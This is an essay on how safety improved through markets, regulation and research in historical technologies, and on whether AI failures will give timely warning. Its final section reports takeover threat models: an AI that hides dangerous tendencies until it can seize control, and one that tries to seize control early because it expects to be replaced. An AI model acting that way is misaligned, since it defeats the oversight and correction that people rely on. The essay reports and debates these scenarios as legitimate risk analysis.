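Steamboat boiler explosions were becoming rarer well before Congress passed its first safety law in 1838, probably in large part because craftsmen improved the machinery a little at a time. On early boats, for example, the main engine drove the pump that fed water to the boilers, so the pump stopped whenever the boat did. The fires kept burning at the dock, the water level fell, and the exposed metal weakened. Most explosions happened at or near docks. By the early 1850s many boats had a separate pump, called the "doctor", that kept working when the boat stopped.

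The 1838 law, which Congress passed after an explosion near Cincinnati killed 151 people, achieved very little. It required two inspections a year but set no standard for them, and inspectors depended entirely on the $5 the boat's owner paid for each one. It also made an explosion evidence of negligence, which should have helped victims sue, but few did, partly because owners often could not afford damages. In ten years, prosecutors brought only 18 cases under the law's manslaughter section and won nine, according to The Waterways Journal's *Subchapter M Is the Latest in a Series of Marine Regulatory Systems* (2018). Langlois and colleagues could not detect any effect of the law on explosions or deaths.

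A second law, in 1852, was much more effective. It created a federal inspection service and limited boilers to 110 pounds of pressure per square inch. Each boat had to have a safety valve in a locked case, where the crew couldn't tamper with it. Inspectors had to test every boiler once a year by filling it with water at one and a half times its working pressure. Because water stores very little energy under pressure, a weak boiler would leak or crack during the test without exploding, so inspectors could find dangerous boilers before they killed anyone.

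Langlois and colleagues' projections imply that about 130 explosions would have occurred between 1853 and 1860 if the trend before the law had continued. There were 47. At about 12 deaths per explosion, the difference is roughly 1,000 lives. But the explosion rate went from 77% below the projection in 1853 to only 42% below it in 1860, a level the old trend would have reached about four years later. The law may mostly have brought forward improvements that would have come anyway.

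Markets and rules both made steamboats safer, but neither did much to explain why boilers exploded. Engineers knew that explosions were more common when the water was low, but a popular theory held that water in a hot boiler split into hydrogen and oxygen and the hydrogen then exploded. With money from the US Treasury, scientists at the Franklin Institute in Philadelphia tested such theories from 1831 to 1836, sometimes by blowing up boilers in a quarry, and proved this one wrong. Few people on the rivers read their report, which had a separate print run of only 500 copies, but a government report in 1849 reprinted long extracts in 10,000 copies. Langlois and colleagues suggest that this research may have improved safety more than regulation did, although their statistics don't measure its effect.

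The regulators also made mistakes. The Treasury introduced the controversial Evans safety guard, which relied on an alloy that melted when the boiler overheated. Bernhardt's *The Practical Engineers' Rebellion* (2008) is about the device's failure.

Private insurers did some of the boiler inspection on land. The Hartford Steam Boiler Inspection and Insurance Company, founded in 1866, insured factory boilers and had its own experts inspect them. The company could afford to cover the loss from an explosion, but owners who didn't want an inspector could go without insurance. After a boiler explosion at a shoe factory in Massachusetts killed 58 people in 1905, the state wrote a detailed boiler code, and engineers later developed a national one.

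### Airliners

The FAA's *William P. MacCracken, Jr*, a short biography of the first federal aviation regulator, recounts how American aviation companies themselves pressed the government to set safety standards. Under the Air Commerce Act of 1926, pilots, mechanics and aircraft in commercial service needed licences.

The Act required the Commerce Department to make the causes of accidents public, but pilots, manufacturers and airlines protested when it published its first detailed reports. Officials then published only statistics (Johnson 2000, *The "Rock"*). After a fatal crash in January 1930, the airline's employees destroyed the wreckage with a federal inspector's permission. The inspector explained that the government was "trying to sell aviation to the public".

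Officials had a serious argument for secrecy. They could not explain one crash until a friend of the dead pilot told them in confidence that the two men had been drinking. The friend might have said nothing if a lawyer could have used the statement in court. But officials also gave some of their findings to the airlines while refusing them to the victims' families. After a crash in March 1931 killed Knute Rockne, the country's best-known football coach, and seven other people, the department gave in and disclosed what it had found.

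The wooden wing of Rockne's aircraft had broken off in flight. Officials temporarily grounded similar aircraft, passengers avoided them, and airlines soon turned to all-metal designs. Customers and competitors responded quickly once they knew what had gone wrong, but getting that information to them had taken a law, more than two years of pressure from newspapers and senators, and the death of a famous man. American law now makes investigators' reports public but keeps them out of lawsuits for damages, so that witnesses will speak frankly.

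Flying has become far safer since then. According to a study reported by MIT News, a passenger's risk of dying fell from 1 in 350,000 boardings in 1968–77 to 1 in 13.7 million in 2018–22. Arnold Barnett, one of the researchers, credits better technology, extensive training and the public bodies that regulate airlines and investigate crashes. Nobody can say how much each contributed, because commercial aviation has had all of them for most of its history.

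In 2018–22, airline passengers in the countries with the worst safety records were 36.5 times as likely to die per boarding as those in the countries with the best. Airlines everywhere buy aircraft from the same few manufacturers, so much of the gap probably comes from training, maintenance, airports and supervision. Wealth helps to pay for all of these, which fits Wildavsky's argument that wealth makes societies safer.

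The industry also sets rules for itself. Airlines that pass its main safety audit had 0.98 accidents per million flights in 2025, compared with 2.55 for other airlines, according to IATA (2026), the trade association that runs the audit, though careful airlines may be more likely to sign up. IATA also found that governments had completed only 63% of the accident reports due for 2019–2023 in line with their treaty obligations. The share was 81% in Russia and its neighbours but 19% in Africa, which also has the highest accident rate.

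Even a prompt and public signal may not be enough to prevent a second accident. A Boeing 737 MAX crashed in October 2018 because a faulty sensor triggered software that pushed the nose down. Regulators let other 737 MAXs keep flying until the same software caused a second crash five months later. The two accidents killed 346 people. Boeing and its customers lost billions of dollars, regulators grounded the model for 20 months in the US, and engineers rewrote the software.

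### Leaded petrol and CFCs

Thomas Midgley, an engineer at General Motors, discovered in 1921 that adding a little lead to petrol made engines run more smoothly. In 1928, his team found that chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs) made excellent refrigerants. Both products were great commercial successes but did harm that their users could not see.

The danger of leaded petrol seemed clear early on. Workers who made the additive began to hallucinate, and in October 1924 five died at a refinery in New Jersey. The manufacturer suspended sales the following year. A committee appointed by the US Surgeon General examined drivers and garage workers and found no good reason for a ban, but it warned that wider use might reveal a danger and asked for further research. Factories improved safety, and sales resumed in 1926. For the next four decades, industry-funded scientists did most of the research.

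The manufacturers had largely stopped the acute poisoning in factories that the deaths revealed. But exhaust fumes were also giving millions of children small doses of lead, which damaged their brains without making them visibly ill. Parents could not tell when lead was the cause of a child's poor marks. They also could not do much to protect their own children by buying unleaded petrol, because most of the lead in the air came from other people's cars.

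In 1965 the geochemist Clair Patterson argued that Americans were carrying about a hundred times the natural amount of lead. The US began to phase out leaded petrol in the 1970s, and the average level of lead in Americans' blood fell by 78% between the late 1970s and about 1990. Children already harmed did not recover so easily. *Half of US Population Exposed to Adverse Lead Levels in Early Childhood* (McFarland, Hauer and Reuben, 2022) estimated that lead had lowered the IQ of Americans alive in 2015 by an average of 2.6 points. Algeria, the last country to sell leaded petrol for cars, stopped in 2021.

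CFCs were introduced as a safer alternative to earlier refrigerants such as ammonia and sulphur dioxide, which could poison a family if they leaked. CFCs didn't burn and were hardly toxic, and people used them for over forty years without finding a serious fault. More experience of the same kind would have made them look even safer.

In 1974 the chemists Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland calculated that CFCs were so stable that they would drift up to the stratosphere before sunlight broke them apart. The chlorine they released would destroy ozone, which protects life on Earth from ultraviolet radiation. Nobody had yet measured any loss of ozone due to CFCs, but some American companies removed them from spray cans in 1975 as customers became worried, and the US banned most such sprays in 1978. Concern for their reputation can therefore lead companies to act before anyone has shown harm, at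 least when a substitute is cheap and the product is easy to avoid. Other uses of CFCs continued to grow.

In 1985, British scientists reported that springtime ozone over part of Antarctica had fallen by more than a third. Molina and Rowland had been right that CFCs endangered the ozone layer, but no one had predicted this "hole", because existing models left out reactions on ice clouds high above the pole. Two years later, governments signed the Montreal Protocol, which at first required industrial countries to halve their use of CFCs. They later agreed to end it almost completely. The rule limited the harm while chemical companies competed to develop substitutes. Some of these were powerful greenhouse gases, and in 2016 governments agreed to cut their use.

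*What Would Have Happened to the Ozone Layer if Chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs) Had Not Been Regulated?* (Newman et al., 2009) modelled a world in which CFC production kept growing by 3% a year. By 2065, that world had lost two thirds of its ozone. Governments would surely have acted before then, so this is not a forecast for a world without the 1987 Montreal Protocol. But acting late would have done lasting damage, because CFCs stay in the air for decades. Even with the Protocol, scientists don't expect the Antarctic ozone layer to return to its 1980 level until about 2066.

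Luck also played a part. Paul Crutzen, who shared a Nobel Prize with Molina and Rowland, pointed out that manufacturers might have chosen compounds based on bromine, which destroys ozone much more efficiently than chlorine. A severe ozone hole could then have formed over the whole world in the 1970s, probably before chemists knew enough to explain it.

Leaded petrol and CFCs are difficult cases for the claim that people learn about safety mainly through use. Hundreds of millions of people used these products, but the decisive warnings came from a geochemist who measured lead to date rocks and from two chemists who wondered where CFCs ended up after they were released.

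### Two nuclear tests

The physicists who built the first atomic bomb could not use trial and error to find out whether it would ignite the atmosphere. Edward Teller had suggested in 1942 that the explosion might make nitrogen nuclei in the air fuse, and that the heat from this might make more of them fuse until the whole atmosphere had burned.

Such a fire can spread only if the hot gas produces energy faster than it loses it. The physicists compared the two rates at different temperatures, using pessimistic assumptions about how readily nitrogen would react. The losses were always greater, so any fire should go out. They went ahead with the Trinity test in July 1945. When Emil Konopinski, Cloyd Marvin and Teller wrote up the argument a year later, they still thought more work was highly desirable, because the reasoning was complex and they lacked good experimental data.

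Nine years later, American bomb designers got another calculation badly wrong. They expected Castle Bravo, a hydrogen bomb they tested at Bikini Atoll in March 1954, to yield about 6 megatons, but it yielded 15. The bomb's fuel contained two forms of lithium, and the designers had assumed that the more common one, lithium-7, would contribute almost nothing. But very fast neutrons split it and produced tritium, which fed the explosion. Fallout reached inhabited islands and a Japanese fishing boat, whose radio operator died six months later.

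Castle Bravo's designers wanted an accurate prediction, so they had to know every important reaction. The Trinity physicists had an easier task, because they only had to show that one quantity stayed below another and could make pessimistic assumptions wherever they were unsure. But pessimistic assumptions give no protection against something nobody has thought of. If the Trinity physicists had overlooked a reaction, as Castle Bravo's designers did, their safety margin might not have been enough.

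Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2010) explain in *Probing the Improbable* how to allow for such mistakes. The overall chance of disaster is

P(disaster | argument sound) × P(sound) + P(disaster | argument flawed) × P(flawed)

Suppose a calculation puts the risk at one in a billion, but there is a 1 in 1,000 chance that the calculation is seriously flawed, in which case the risk is 1 in 100. The overall risk is then about 1 in 100,000, or 10,000 times the calculated figure. Making the original calculation more precise would hardly change this. Asking a second team to check the result by a different method would help much more. If the second team's argument were equally reliable and its flaws were independent of the first's, the overall risk would fall to about 1 in 90 million.

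The physicists were still right to use theory to judge whether the Trinity test would ignite the atmosphere, since the only decisive experiment was the test itself. They also had well-tested laws about how hot gas loses energy. Engineers have no comparable laws for predicting how a much more capable AI model will behave, so they should assume a much higher chance that a theoretical argument for its safety is flawed.

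### The pause on gene splicing

In the early 1970s, biologists learned to join DNA from different species and copy it in bacteria. Some of them worried that bacteria carrying genes from a tumour virus might escape from a laboratory and spread cancer. In July 1974 the biochemist Paul Berg and ten colleagues asked scientists everywhere to postpone the most worrying experiments, and as far as anyone knows, researchers complied.

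The pause lasted about seven months. In February 1975, about 140 people, most of them scientists, met at Asilomar in California and agreed that most of the work could resume under precautions matched to the danger. The riskier experiments needed sealed laboratories and bacteria too weak to survive outside them, and a few remained off limits. In 1976, the US National Institutes of Health turned these principles into rules for the researchers it funded.

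Scientists also tested the risks they feared. In one set of experiments at a high-security laboratory, they put DNA from a mouse tumour virus into bacteria and gave the bacteria to mice. The bacteria were far less dangerous than the virus itself. Officials began to relax the rules in 1978, and by the early 1980s most experiments no longer needed special approval. Research done under the precautionary rules had produced the evidence for relaxing them, which critics such as Thierer say seldom happens.

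The rules hindered some research, but they may have redirected discovery more than they stopped it. A Harvard team that wanted to copy the human insulin gene had to take its work to a military laboratory in England, where the experiment failed. Genentech, a new company, built the gene from chemicals instead, partly because the rules didn't cover synthetic DNA. Its scientists produced human insulin in bacteria in 1978, and American regulators approved it as a medicine four years later.

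Asilomar shows that a short pause can do little harm and can be lifted, but not that the pause prevented a disaster, because the danger seems to have been small. The circumstances were also unusually favourable to a pause, since few people knew how to do the work, most of them depended on public money, and no industry yet had billions of dollars at stake. The pause also didn't stop anyone working in secret. At about the same time, the Soviet Union was starting a large programme to develop biological weapons using the new techniques.

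### Is survival evidence of safety?

Anyone who can look back at these cases lives in a world where none of them ended in ruin. *Anthropic Shadow* (Ćirković, Sandberg and Bostrom, 2010) argues that this distorts what people can learn from the past. If 1,000 inhabited planets each had a 50% chance of a giant volcanic eruption in some period, about 500 would have one. If people survived on only 50 of those, 550 planets would still have people, and 50 of the 550, or 9%, would have had an eruption. Survivors who estimated the risk from that record would put it at 9%, when it was 50%.

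People estimating the risk of a catastrophe can observe only histories in which they survived, which creates an observation selection effect. If P is the chance of the catastrophe and Q the chance of surviving it, the share of surviving planets that have had one is PQ/(1 − P + PQ). This share approaches zero as Q does, even if P is large. Ćirković and colleagues conclude that people should have no confidence in probability estimates based on the historical record when the event would be certain to cause human extinction.

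They were writing mainly about natural dangers such as asteroids and volcanoes. Other evidence can sometimes avoid the selection effect. Astronomers, for instance, can count the asteroids still in the sky instead of relying on old craters. Tegmark and Bostrom's *How unlikely is a doomsday catastrophe?* sets an upper limit, unbiased by the selection effect, on the rate of cosmic catastrophes. But a limit on natural catastrophes is little help in estimating dangers that depend on human technology.

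Some people apply the same reasoning to nuclear war and say that surviving the Cold War proves nothing, because even if humanity had died out in 99% of possible histories, everyone now alive would be living in the other 1%. Jessica Taylor's *SSA rejects anthropic shadow, too* describes and rejects this version of the argument.

The philosopher Teruji Thomas makes the most careful case against the anthropic shadow effect in *Dispelling the Anthropic Shadow* (2024). Thomas accepts that survivors will, on average, find too few catastrophes in their past. But survival is also evidence that catastrophes are rare, since people are more likely to survive when catastrophes are rare. Thomas argues that the two effects cancel out, so the historical record is a reliable guide to the risk.

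For example, suppose people think it equally likely that eruptions are common, with a 50% chance in each period, or rare, with a 5% chance. Nine out of ten eruptions kill everyone. The people look back on one period and find no eruption. The chance of this was 50% if eruptions are common and 95% if they are rare, so the probability that they are common falls from 50% to 34%. The calculation would be the same if eruptions never killed anyone. Someone who took survival for granted would consider only the share of survivors with no eruption in their past, which is 91% if eruptions are common and 99.5% if they are rare. The probability would then fall only to 48%, because this calculation leaves out the fact that people are more likely to survive if eruptions are rare.

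Toby Crisford, in *Against Anthropic Shadow*, makes the same point with Russian roulette. You pick one of two guns at random, knowing that one fires 999 times in 1,000 and the other only once in 1,000. You pull the trigger and survive. If you must play again, you should keep the same gun, even though you could never have observed your own death.

The effect might return if there are a great many inhabited planets and people should reason as if they were randomly selected from everyone living at the same stage of their planet's history. Crisford finds that comparison group arbitrary. A participant in an online discussion of *Dispelling the Anthropic Shadow* described a similar rule that would preserve the effect but doubted that anyone endorses it.

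The objections seem right, at least for a single planet, but a short record of survival is still weak evidence of safety. Nuclear weapons have existed for 81 years. If they had carried a 1% risk of ruin every year, humanity would have had a 44% chance of avoiding it until now, compared with 99% if the annual risk had been 0.01%. Someone who began by thinking these two figures equally likely should now lower the probability of the higher one from 50% to about 31%.

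Near misses can reveal more because people survive to study them. In 1983 a Soviet warning system reported American missiles that didn't exist, and the officer on duty, Stanislav Petrov, correctly judged it a false alarm. Counting only nuclear wars would leave out this incident. The AI incidents of 2026 could be valuable in the same way, provided they resemble the disasters people fear more closely than the poisoning of refinery workers resembled the harm to children who breathed exhaust fumes.

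### The cases compared

If an error had ruined society, no one would be left to read about it, so past outcomes alone can't confirm the premise that society survives its errors. The table therefore classifies Trinity and gene splicing by what people feared at the time, and the other cases by what happened.

| Case | Prompt signal? | Limited loss? | Loss fell on those who erred? | Reversible? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
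| Steam boilers | Yes | Yes | Partly | Yes, apart from the deaths |
| Airliners | Yes, once reports were public | Yes | Partly | Yes, apart from the deaths |
| Leaded petrol | Only for factory workers | Yes, but worldwide | Hardly | Use yes, brain damage mostly no |
| CFCs | No | Only because governments acted | Hardly | Over many decades |
| Trinity | Yes, but too late to help | No | Yes, along with everyone else | No |
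| Castle Bravo | Yes | Yes | Hardly | Testing yes, contamination only slowly |
| Gene splicing | Perhaps not | Unknown | Partly | Perhaps not |

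## What precautionary rules have cost and how regulators err

Biologists relaxed the strict rules on gene splicing within a few years, after experiments suggested the danger was small. Governments have restricted nuclear power and medicines for much longer, and economists have measured some of the cost. Their studies are the best available test of the discovery argument's fifth premise, that regulators have no comparable way of finding and correcting their errors.

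### Closing reactors after Fukushima

In March 2011, a tsunami caused a meltdown at the Fukushima Daiichi nuclear plant in Japan. Germany soon closed eight of its seventeen reactors permanently and decided to close the others by 2022. To estimate what this cost, Jarvis, Deschenes and Jha (2020), in *The Private and External Costs of Germany’s Nuclear Phase-Out*, trained a machine-learning model on hourly data about demand, weather, fuel prices and output. They used it to predict how much each German power station would produce with and without the closures.

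The closures removed about 53 terawatt-hours of nuclear electricity a year. Hard coal replaced more than half of it, and imports and gas replaced most of the rest. Jarvis and colleagues calculated from the power stations' emissions that the extra air pollution killed about 1,100 people a year. They put the total cost at $12.2 billion a year, over 70% of it from these deaths. When they used readings from pollution monitors instead, their estimate of the cost of the deaths was about half as large. They later published a revised version under the same title that put the total at €3 billion to €8 billion a year, so the figure of 1,100 deaths may be too high.

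The closures also made a nuclear accident less likely. Jarvis and colleagues took the highest estimate of the cost of Fukushima, about $750 billion, and calculated that closures costing $12 billion a year for 21 years would be worthwhile only if the chance of such an accident was at least about one in three. They cite a study that gives even odds of an accident on that scale somewhere in the world every 60 to 150 years. Germany had less than 4% of the world's reactors, so if they were as safe as the average, its risk over 21 years was at most about 1%. At that risk, even closures costing €3 billion a year would be worthwhile only if an accident cost more than €6 trillion, nearly ten times the highest estimate for Fukushima.

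Germany did not correct this error even after Russia invaded Ukraine in 2022 and imported fuel became scarce. The government only delayed its plan by a few months.

Japan stopped all its reactors within 14 months of the Fukushima accident. Power companies burned more imported fuel, and by the end of 2014 household electricity prices had risen by 38% in the Tokyo region but only about 15% in regions that had used little nuclear power. In *Be Cautious with the Precautionary Principle*, Neidell, Uchida and Veronesi (2019) used these differences to estimate how prices affected deaths. Households used less electricity as it became more expensive, especially in winter, and freezing weather became more deadly. They estimated that higher prices caused 1,280 additional deaths between 2011 and 2014 in 21 cities with 28% of the population, or more than 4,500 if the rest of the country responded the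 same way.

Neidell and colleagues compared this with 1,232 deaths from the evacuation around Fukushima and a projected 130 from radiation, and concluded that the shutdown had contributed to more deaths than the accident. But the 4,500 deaths should be weighed against the lower risk of future accidents, because the shutdown could not have prevented one that had already happened. Most of the deaths attributed to the accident also resulted from a precaution, the evacuation. The revised version, published in 2021 as *The Unintended Effects from Halting Nuclear Power Production*, leaves the comparison out of its abstract.

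*Energy Saving May Kill* (He and Tanaka, 2023) estimates a much larger number, nearly 7,710 premature deaths a year, from the government's campaigns to save electricity. Officials set regional targets of up to 15%, advised people to set air conditioners no lower than 28°C, and suggested using fans instead. Deaths rose most where the targets were highest, particularly on very hot days. The paper attributes only 10% to 30% of the fall in electricity use to higher prices, which may explain why Neidell and colleagues found no effect of prices on deaths from heat. Many of these deaths therefore depended on how officials dealt with the shortage, and a campaign that told elderly people to keep their air conditioning on might have prevented some.

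### Two kinds of error in approving medicines

A regulator can allow something harmful or block something useful. American drug regulation has examples of both.

In 1937 a company sold a liquid form of the antibacterial drug sulfanilamide without checking whether the solvent was poisonous. It was, and more than 100 people died, many of them children. Congress responded with a 1938 law that required companies to give the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) evidence that a new drug was safe. If the agency didn't object in time, the company could start selling the drug.

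Under that law, FDA medical officer Frances Kelsey kept the sedative thalidomide off the American market because its maker had not tested it adequately. Elsewhere, thousands of babies were born with severe deformities after their mothers took it during pregnancy. But the law hardly controlled experimental use. Seidman, in *The Politics of Policy Analysis* (1977), reports that American doctors received over 2.5 million "experimental" tablets and gave them to about 20,000 patients, ten of whom had deformed babies.

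The thalidomide scandal helped to pass a stricter law in 1962. The law gave the FDA control over trials on people, through which the ten babies had been harmed. It also removed the agency's deadline and required companies to prove that a drug worked, although nobody had doubted that thalidomide was an effective sedative.

Peltzman (1973), in *An Evaluation of Consumer Protection Legislation*, estimated what the new requirements cost. He used drug sales and spending on doctors to model how many new chemical compounds companies introduced each year from 1948 to 1962. The model predicted about 41 a year after the law, but companies introduced only 16. The US introduced slightly more new drugs than Britain in 1960–61, but only about half as many in 1966–71.

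Patients lost nothing if the missing drugs were useless. Peltzman reasoned that doctors would stop prescribing a useless drug after some experience with it, so its sales would fall. But drugs introduced before the law kept their share of the market over the next four years. He concluded that few of them had been useless and that the law cost patients a net $330 million to $400 million a year, equivalent to a 5% to 10% tax on prescriptions. He warned readers to treat these figures as orders of magnitude.

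The count of missing drugs is more convincing than the value Peltzman put on them. Seidman points out that doctors don't pay for the drugs they prescribe, get much of their information from the manufacturers, and can't learn much from their own patients without large controlled trials. Many patients recover whatever they take, so steady sales may show only that a drug is popular. By 1984, a government review of about 3,400 medicines sold before the 1962 law had found more than 1,000 of them ineffective. The count has weaknesses too, because the number of new compounds had already fallen from 63 in 1959 to 27 just before the law, and Peltzman's prediction that the number would recover depends on a formula he fitted to 15 years of data.

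Regulators eventually responded to such criticism. Mulligan (2021), in *Peltzman Revisited*, notes that the White House's economic advisers were citing Peltzman by 1975. In 1992 Congress let the FDA charge companies fees on the condition that it met speed targets. Approvals became faster, and a later study found that this reduced safety very little.

Progress was slower for generic drugs, which are copies of medicines patients have already used for years. A 1984 law gave the FDA 180 days to decide on each application, but set no penalty for missing the deadline. By 2015 the typical approval took 42 months. After a new commissioner made competition a priority in 2017, approvals rose from 54 a month to 73.

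Regulators do correct their errors through outside research, elections and new appointments, although this can take decades. Premise 5 is therefore too strong if it means that they never do. Companies usually face pressure sooner, since customers made to wait 42 months would usually leave well before then.

### Why regulators get more blame for some errors

Suppose a new heart drug has a 90% chance of saving 1,000 people a year and a 10% chance of killing 500. Approving it would save 850 lives a year on average. But if it kills 500 people, newspapers will print their names and legislators will ask which official approved it. If the official rejects the drug, the families of people it would have saved will blame heart disease. Suppose the public notices every death from a bad drug but only one in fifty of the deaths from rejecting a good one. The official can expect blame for 50 deaths after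 approving the drug and for 18 after rejecting it, so rejecting it is better for the official's career.

President Kennedy gave Kelsey a medal for keeping thalidomide off the market. She deserved it, but officials are seldom honored for approving a good drug six months early.

The same bias affects decisions about energy. Deschenes (2022), in *Out of phase*, observes that Germans can easily picture a nuclear accident, but that a death from air pollution is hard to trace to a particular power station. In a 2015 survey, 81% of Germans supported the nuclear closures. Their government may have understood the costs and still followed the voters.

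Large private organisations can be too cautious for similar reasons. Peltzman expected hospital committees to be better than ordinary doctors at spotting useless drugs. Before the 1962 law, new drugs at first made up a much smaller share of hospitals' purchases than of other buyers', but hospitals doubled that share within four years and almost caught up. He suggested that hospitals might have feared the publicity from a mistake that affected many patients.

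Officials who regulate AI may not share drug regulators' bias towards caution. Drug regulators remember thalidomide, but nobody has experienced an AI catastrophe. An official who delays a model will immediately hear complaints from the laboratory, its customers and politicians worried about China, while nobody will know if the delay prevented a disaster. An official who approved a model that caused human extinction would never face an inquiry. Until a serious accident happens, officials may be under more pressure to approve too much than too little.

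### Rules that suit established firms

An industry can capture its regulator without bribery. If a rule costs each of 100 million customers $1 a year and brings two companies $50 million each, the companies will hire lobbyists and the customers will barely notice. Officials also depend on the industry for information and sometimes for their next job.

Rules that impose high fixed costs protect large firms even when nobody intends them to. In 1938, according to Seidman, the drug company Parke-Davis needed a 27-page report to market a new preparation. In 1968 its application for an anaesthetic ran to about 72,000 pages. A large company can spread the cost of such an application over many products, but a small one may have to sell its drug to a bigger competitor or abandon it.

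Slow approvals can also protect incumbents. Mulligan cites FDA figures showing that generics are 6% cheaper than the original drug when one company makes them, but 48% cheaper when two do. After approvals sped up in 2017, the share price crashed at Teva, the largest holder of generic approvals. Its chief executive blamed the extra competition.

AI companies that ask for regulation are suspected of seeking rules that favour them. When Amodei outlined a law for frontier laboratories in November 2026, David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, called the plan "regulatory capture", Axios reported. The charge is plausible, because a laboratory that already employs hundreds of safety researchers can meet a testing requirement more easily than a start-up can.

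However, firms caught in a race may also sincerely want common limits. Outsiders can't tell which motive is stronger, and it may not matter much. DuPont, the largest producer of CFCs, stood to profit from substitutes when it supported international limits in 1986, but the limits still protected the ozone layer. It is more useful to ask whom a rule burdens. Requirements that apply only to the most expensive training runs fall mainly on the leading laboratories, including the ones that asked for them, while requiring every developer to have a licence would burden newcomers most.

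Capture can also make a regulator too lenient, as when an American inspector allowed an airline to destroy the wreckage of a crash in 1930. Someone who expects AI companies to control their regulator has as much reason to doubt that its rules will keep people safe as to doubt that they will treat newcomers fairly.

### Control as a source of catastrophe

A central authority's mistake can affect everyone at once. Japan got about 30% of its electricity from nuclear power before its reactors stopped, and afterward nearly the whole country had to save electricity in the same summers. Only Okinawa, which had never used nuclear power, had no saving target. Wildavsky's argument for variety also applies to a safety method that every AI laboratory has to use.

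A single global authority would also make errors harder to find, because nobody could see how other rules would have worked. Peltzman could compare the US with Britain because they had different rules, and American parents were lucky that their regulator did not follow others in allowing thalidomide. Different national rules give regulators something like the competition that Kirzner thought corrected firms' errors. But this variety is much less useful against a harm that crosses borders, such as an epidemic.

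Concentrated power is a more serious danger. To enforce a worldwide cap on AI training, an authority would have to find large data centres, inspect them and stop anyone who refused to comply. Its leaders could then exempt themselves, train the strongest models in secret and use them to stay in power. If the authority reduced the risk of losing control of AI from 3% to 1% but had a 2% chance of becoming a tyranny that nobody could remove, the total risk of ruin would still be about 3%.

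An agency would have much less power to abuse if it could only delay a model's release until evaluators had checked whether the model helps people make pathogens. Leaving AI unregulated could also concentrate power, because a laboratory far enough ahead of its competitors might gain the same advantages as a corrupt world authority without answering to any government.

### What carries over to AI

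Germany and Japan shut down a technology that people were already using. Their experience is a good guide to what would be lost by switching off existing AI models, but not by delaying the next one, which would leave existing models in use. Drug approval is a closer parallel to delay, and Peltzman's evidence that regulation reduced the number of new drugs is a reason to expect that licensing AI models would prevent some useful ones from ever appearing.

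The drugs and reactors in these studies could do only limited harm, which is why Jarvis and colleagues could put a ceiling of $750 billion on the loss and why the closures look so wasteful. At 1,100 deaths a year, the closures would cause about 23,000 deaths over 21 years. A precaution that caused as many deaths would still save more people than it killed, on average, if it lowered the risk of human extinction by more than about 1 in 350,000. A rule for frontier AI might do that, unlike a reactor closure, but these studies can't show whether it would.

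These cases show how much depends on what people use instead. Germany replaced much of its lost nuclear power with coal. Before regulators approved vaccines against Covid-19, many people took remedies that nobody had shown to be safe or effective, and Mulligan counts this as part of the harm from delay. If a rule holds back a well-tested AI model, some customers will wait, but others may download a model from a country with no such rule and remove its safeguards. A regulator can't foresee every substitute, but the most important one is sometimes obvious. Jarvis and colleagues cite research on the German closures from as early as 2012, and economists broadly agreed that fossil fuels would fill most of the gap.

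## Whether AI failures give warning in time

Restricting reactors and medicines in advance led to many deaths. Letting AI laboratories carry on and writing rules after a small accident would do less harm, but only if small failures come before large ones and people notice them. What people learn from the small failures must also help them prevent the large ones.

### Slow adoption and early failures

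The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor expect AI failures to give warning in time. Their 2025 essay *AI as Normal Technology* compares AI to electricity and predicts that it will take decades to transform the economy. A laboratory may improve a model suddenly, but other companies still have to build products with it, and their customers have to change how they work. Factory owners gained little from electricity for nearly forty years, until they redesigned their factories around it.

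Organisations adopt AI most slowly where mistakes are dangerous. The software company Epic sold hospitals a sepsis detection tool that did well in internal tests but missed two thirds of cases in real use. The tool took into account whether a doctor had already prescribed antibiotics, so in the tests it was partly copying the doctors' conclusions. Narayanan and Kapoor think organisations will continue to give AI important work only after it has done well at less important work. If a robot sent to buy paperclips "as quickly as possible" tried to steal them, its owner would shut it down long before anyone let a similar machine run a factory.

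Narayanan and Kapoor treat deception by AI as an engineering problem. Developers can examine a model's internals, use other AI systems to catch it lying, and strengthen the power grids and computer networks that it might attack. Catastrophic misalignment occurs when an advanced AI system does enormous harm that its developer never intended. Narayanan and Kapoor call this risk "speculative", meaning that the true risk may be zero and that further research could settle the question.

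The Knight First Amendment Institute essay *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention?* favours resilience, as Wildavsky did. It acknowledges that slow adoption gives no protection against deliberate attacks, because an attacker doesn't have to wait for organisations to adopt AI. It proposes screening orders for synthetic biology materials and helping hospitals and power companies find flaws in their own software, instead of restricting models. It notes that restrictions would gain little time, because openly available models are only months behind the best ones.

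### The first system that people can't correct

Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, think there will be no useful rehearsal for the most important failure. Their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* divides the future into a period when AI is too weak to kill everyone or stop people from changing its goals, and a later one when it could do both. Engineers can test their methods only in the first period, but those methods have to work in the second.

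A discussion of *A non-review of "If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies"* quotes the book's supporting material, which compares testing an AI before it becomes powerful to testing a future dictator. Before making a colleague dictator of a country, you could make him pretend dictator of a town and see whether he abuses his position. But the townspeople can still beat him up, so his good behaviour reveals little about what he would do with an army.

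Yudkowsky and Soares also doubt that people would know what to do with a warning. *Won't there be early warnings researchers can use to identify problems?*, from *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, describes the *Titan*, a submersible that took tourists to the wreck of the *Titanic*. Its operator monitored strain on the hull with sensors. In July 2022 passengers heard a loud bang, and the sensors recorded a permanent change. Nobody at the company recognised the danger, and the hull collapsed on a dive in June 2023, killing everyone aboard.

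When a fire killed the crew of Apollo 1 in 1967, engineers understood the spacecraft well enough to trace the probable cause to a worn wire near a leaking coolant pipe. *Will there be warning shots?*, from *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, argues that AI laboratories instead retrain a misbehaving model until the behaviour becomes rare, without finding out what caused it. People may also learn the wrong lesson from a disaster, because any they survive will come from a fairly weak AI system. If a terrorist used AI to start an epidemic, for example, laboratories might say they needed to build a smarter model to defend against the next one.

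An alignment researcher in the *A non-review* discussion replied that there won't be a single leap from pretend dictator to real one, because laboratories will release many generations of models and give each more responsible work than the last. To stay hidden, a dangerous tendency would have to escape notice in every generation, while the models still made mistakes at everything else. The researcher accepted that people might explain the failures away, but thought they would then have "had many shots and missed them all".

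Others in the discussion answered that developers would fix the failures they saw but would still have to rely on untested methods when a model first became able to seize control. One added that a model with only a 10% chance of seizing control might try anyway if it expected stronger AI systems to replace it. Laboratories replace their models often, which makes early, clumsy attempts more likely, though a model whose successors shared its goals would lose nothing by waiting.

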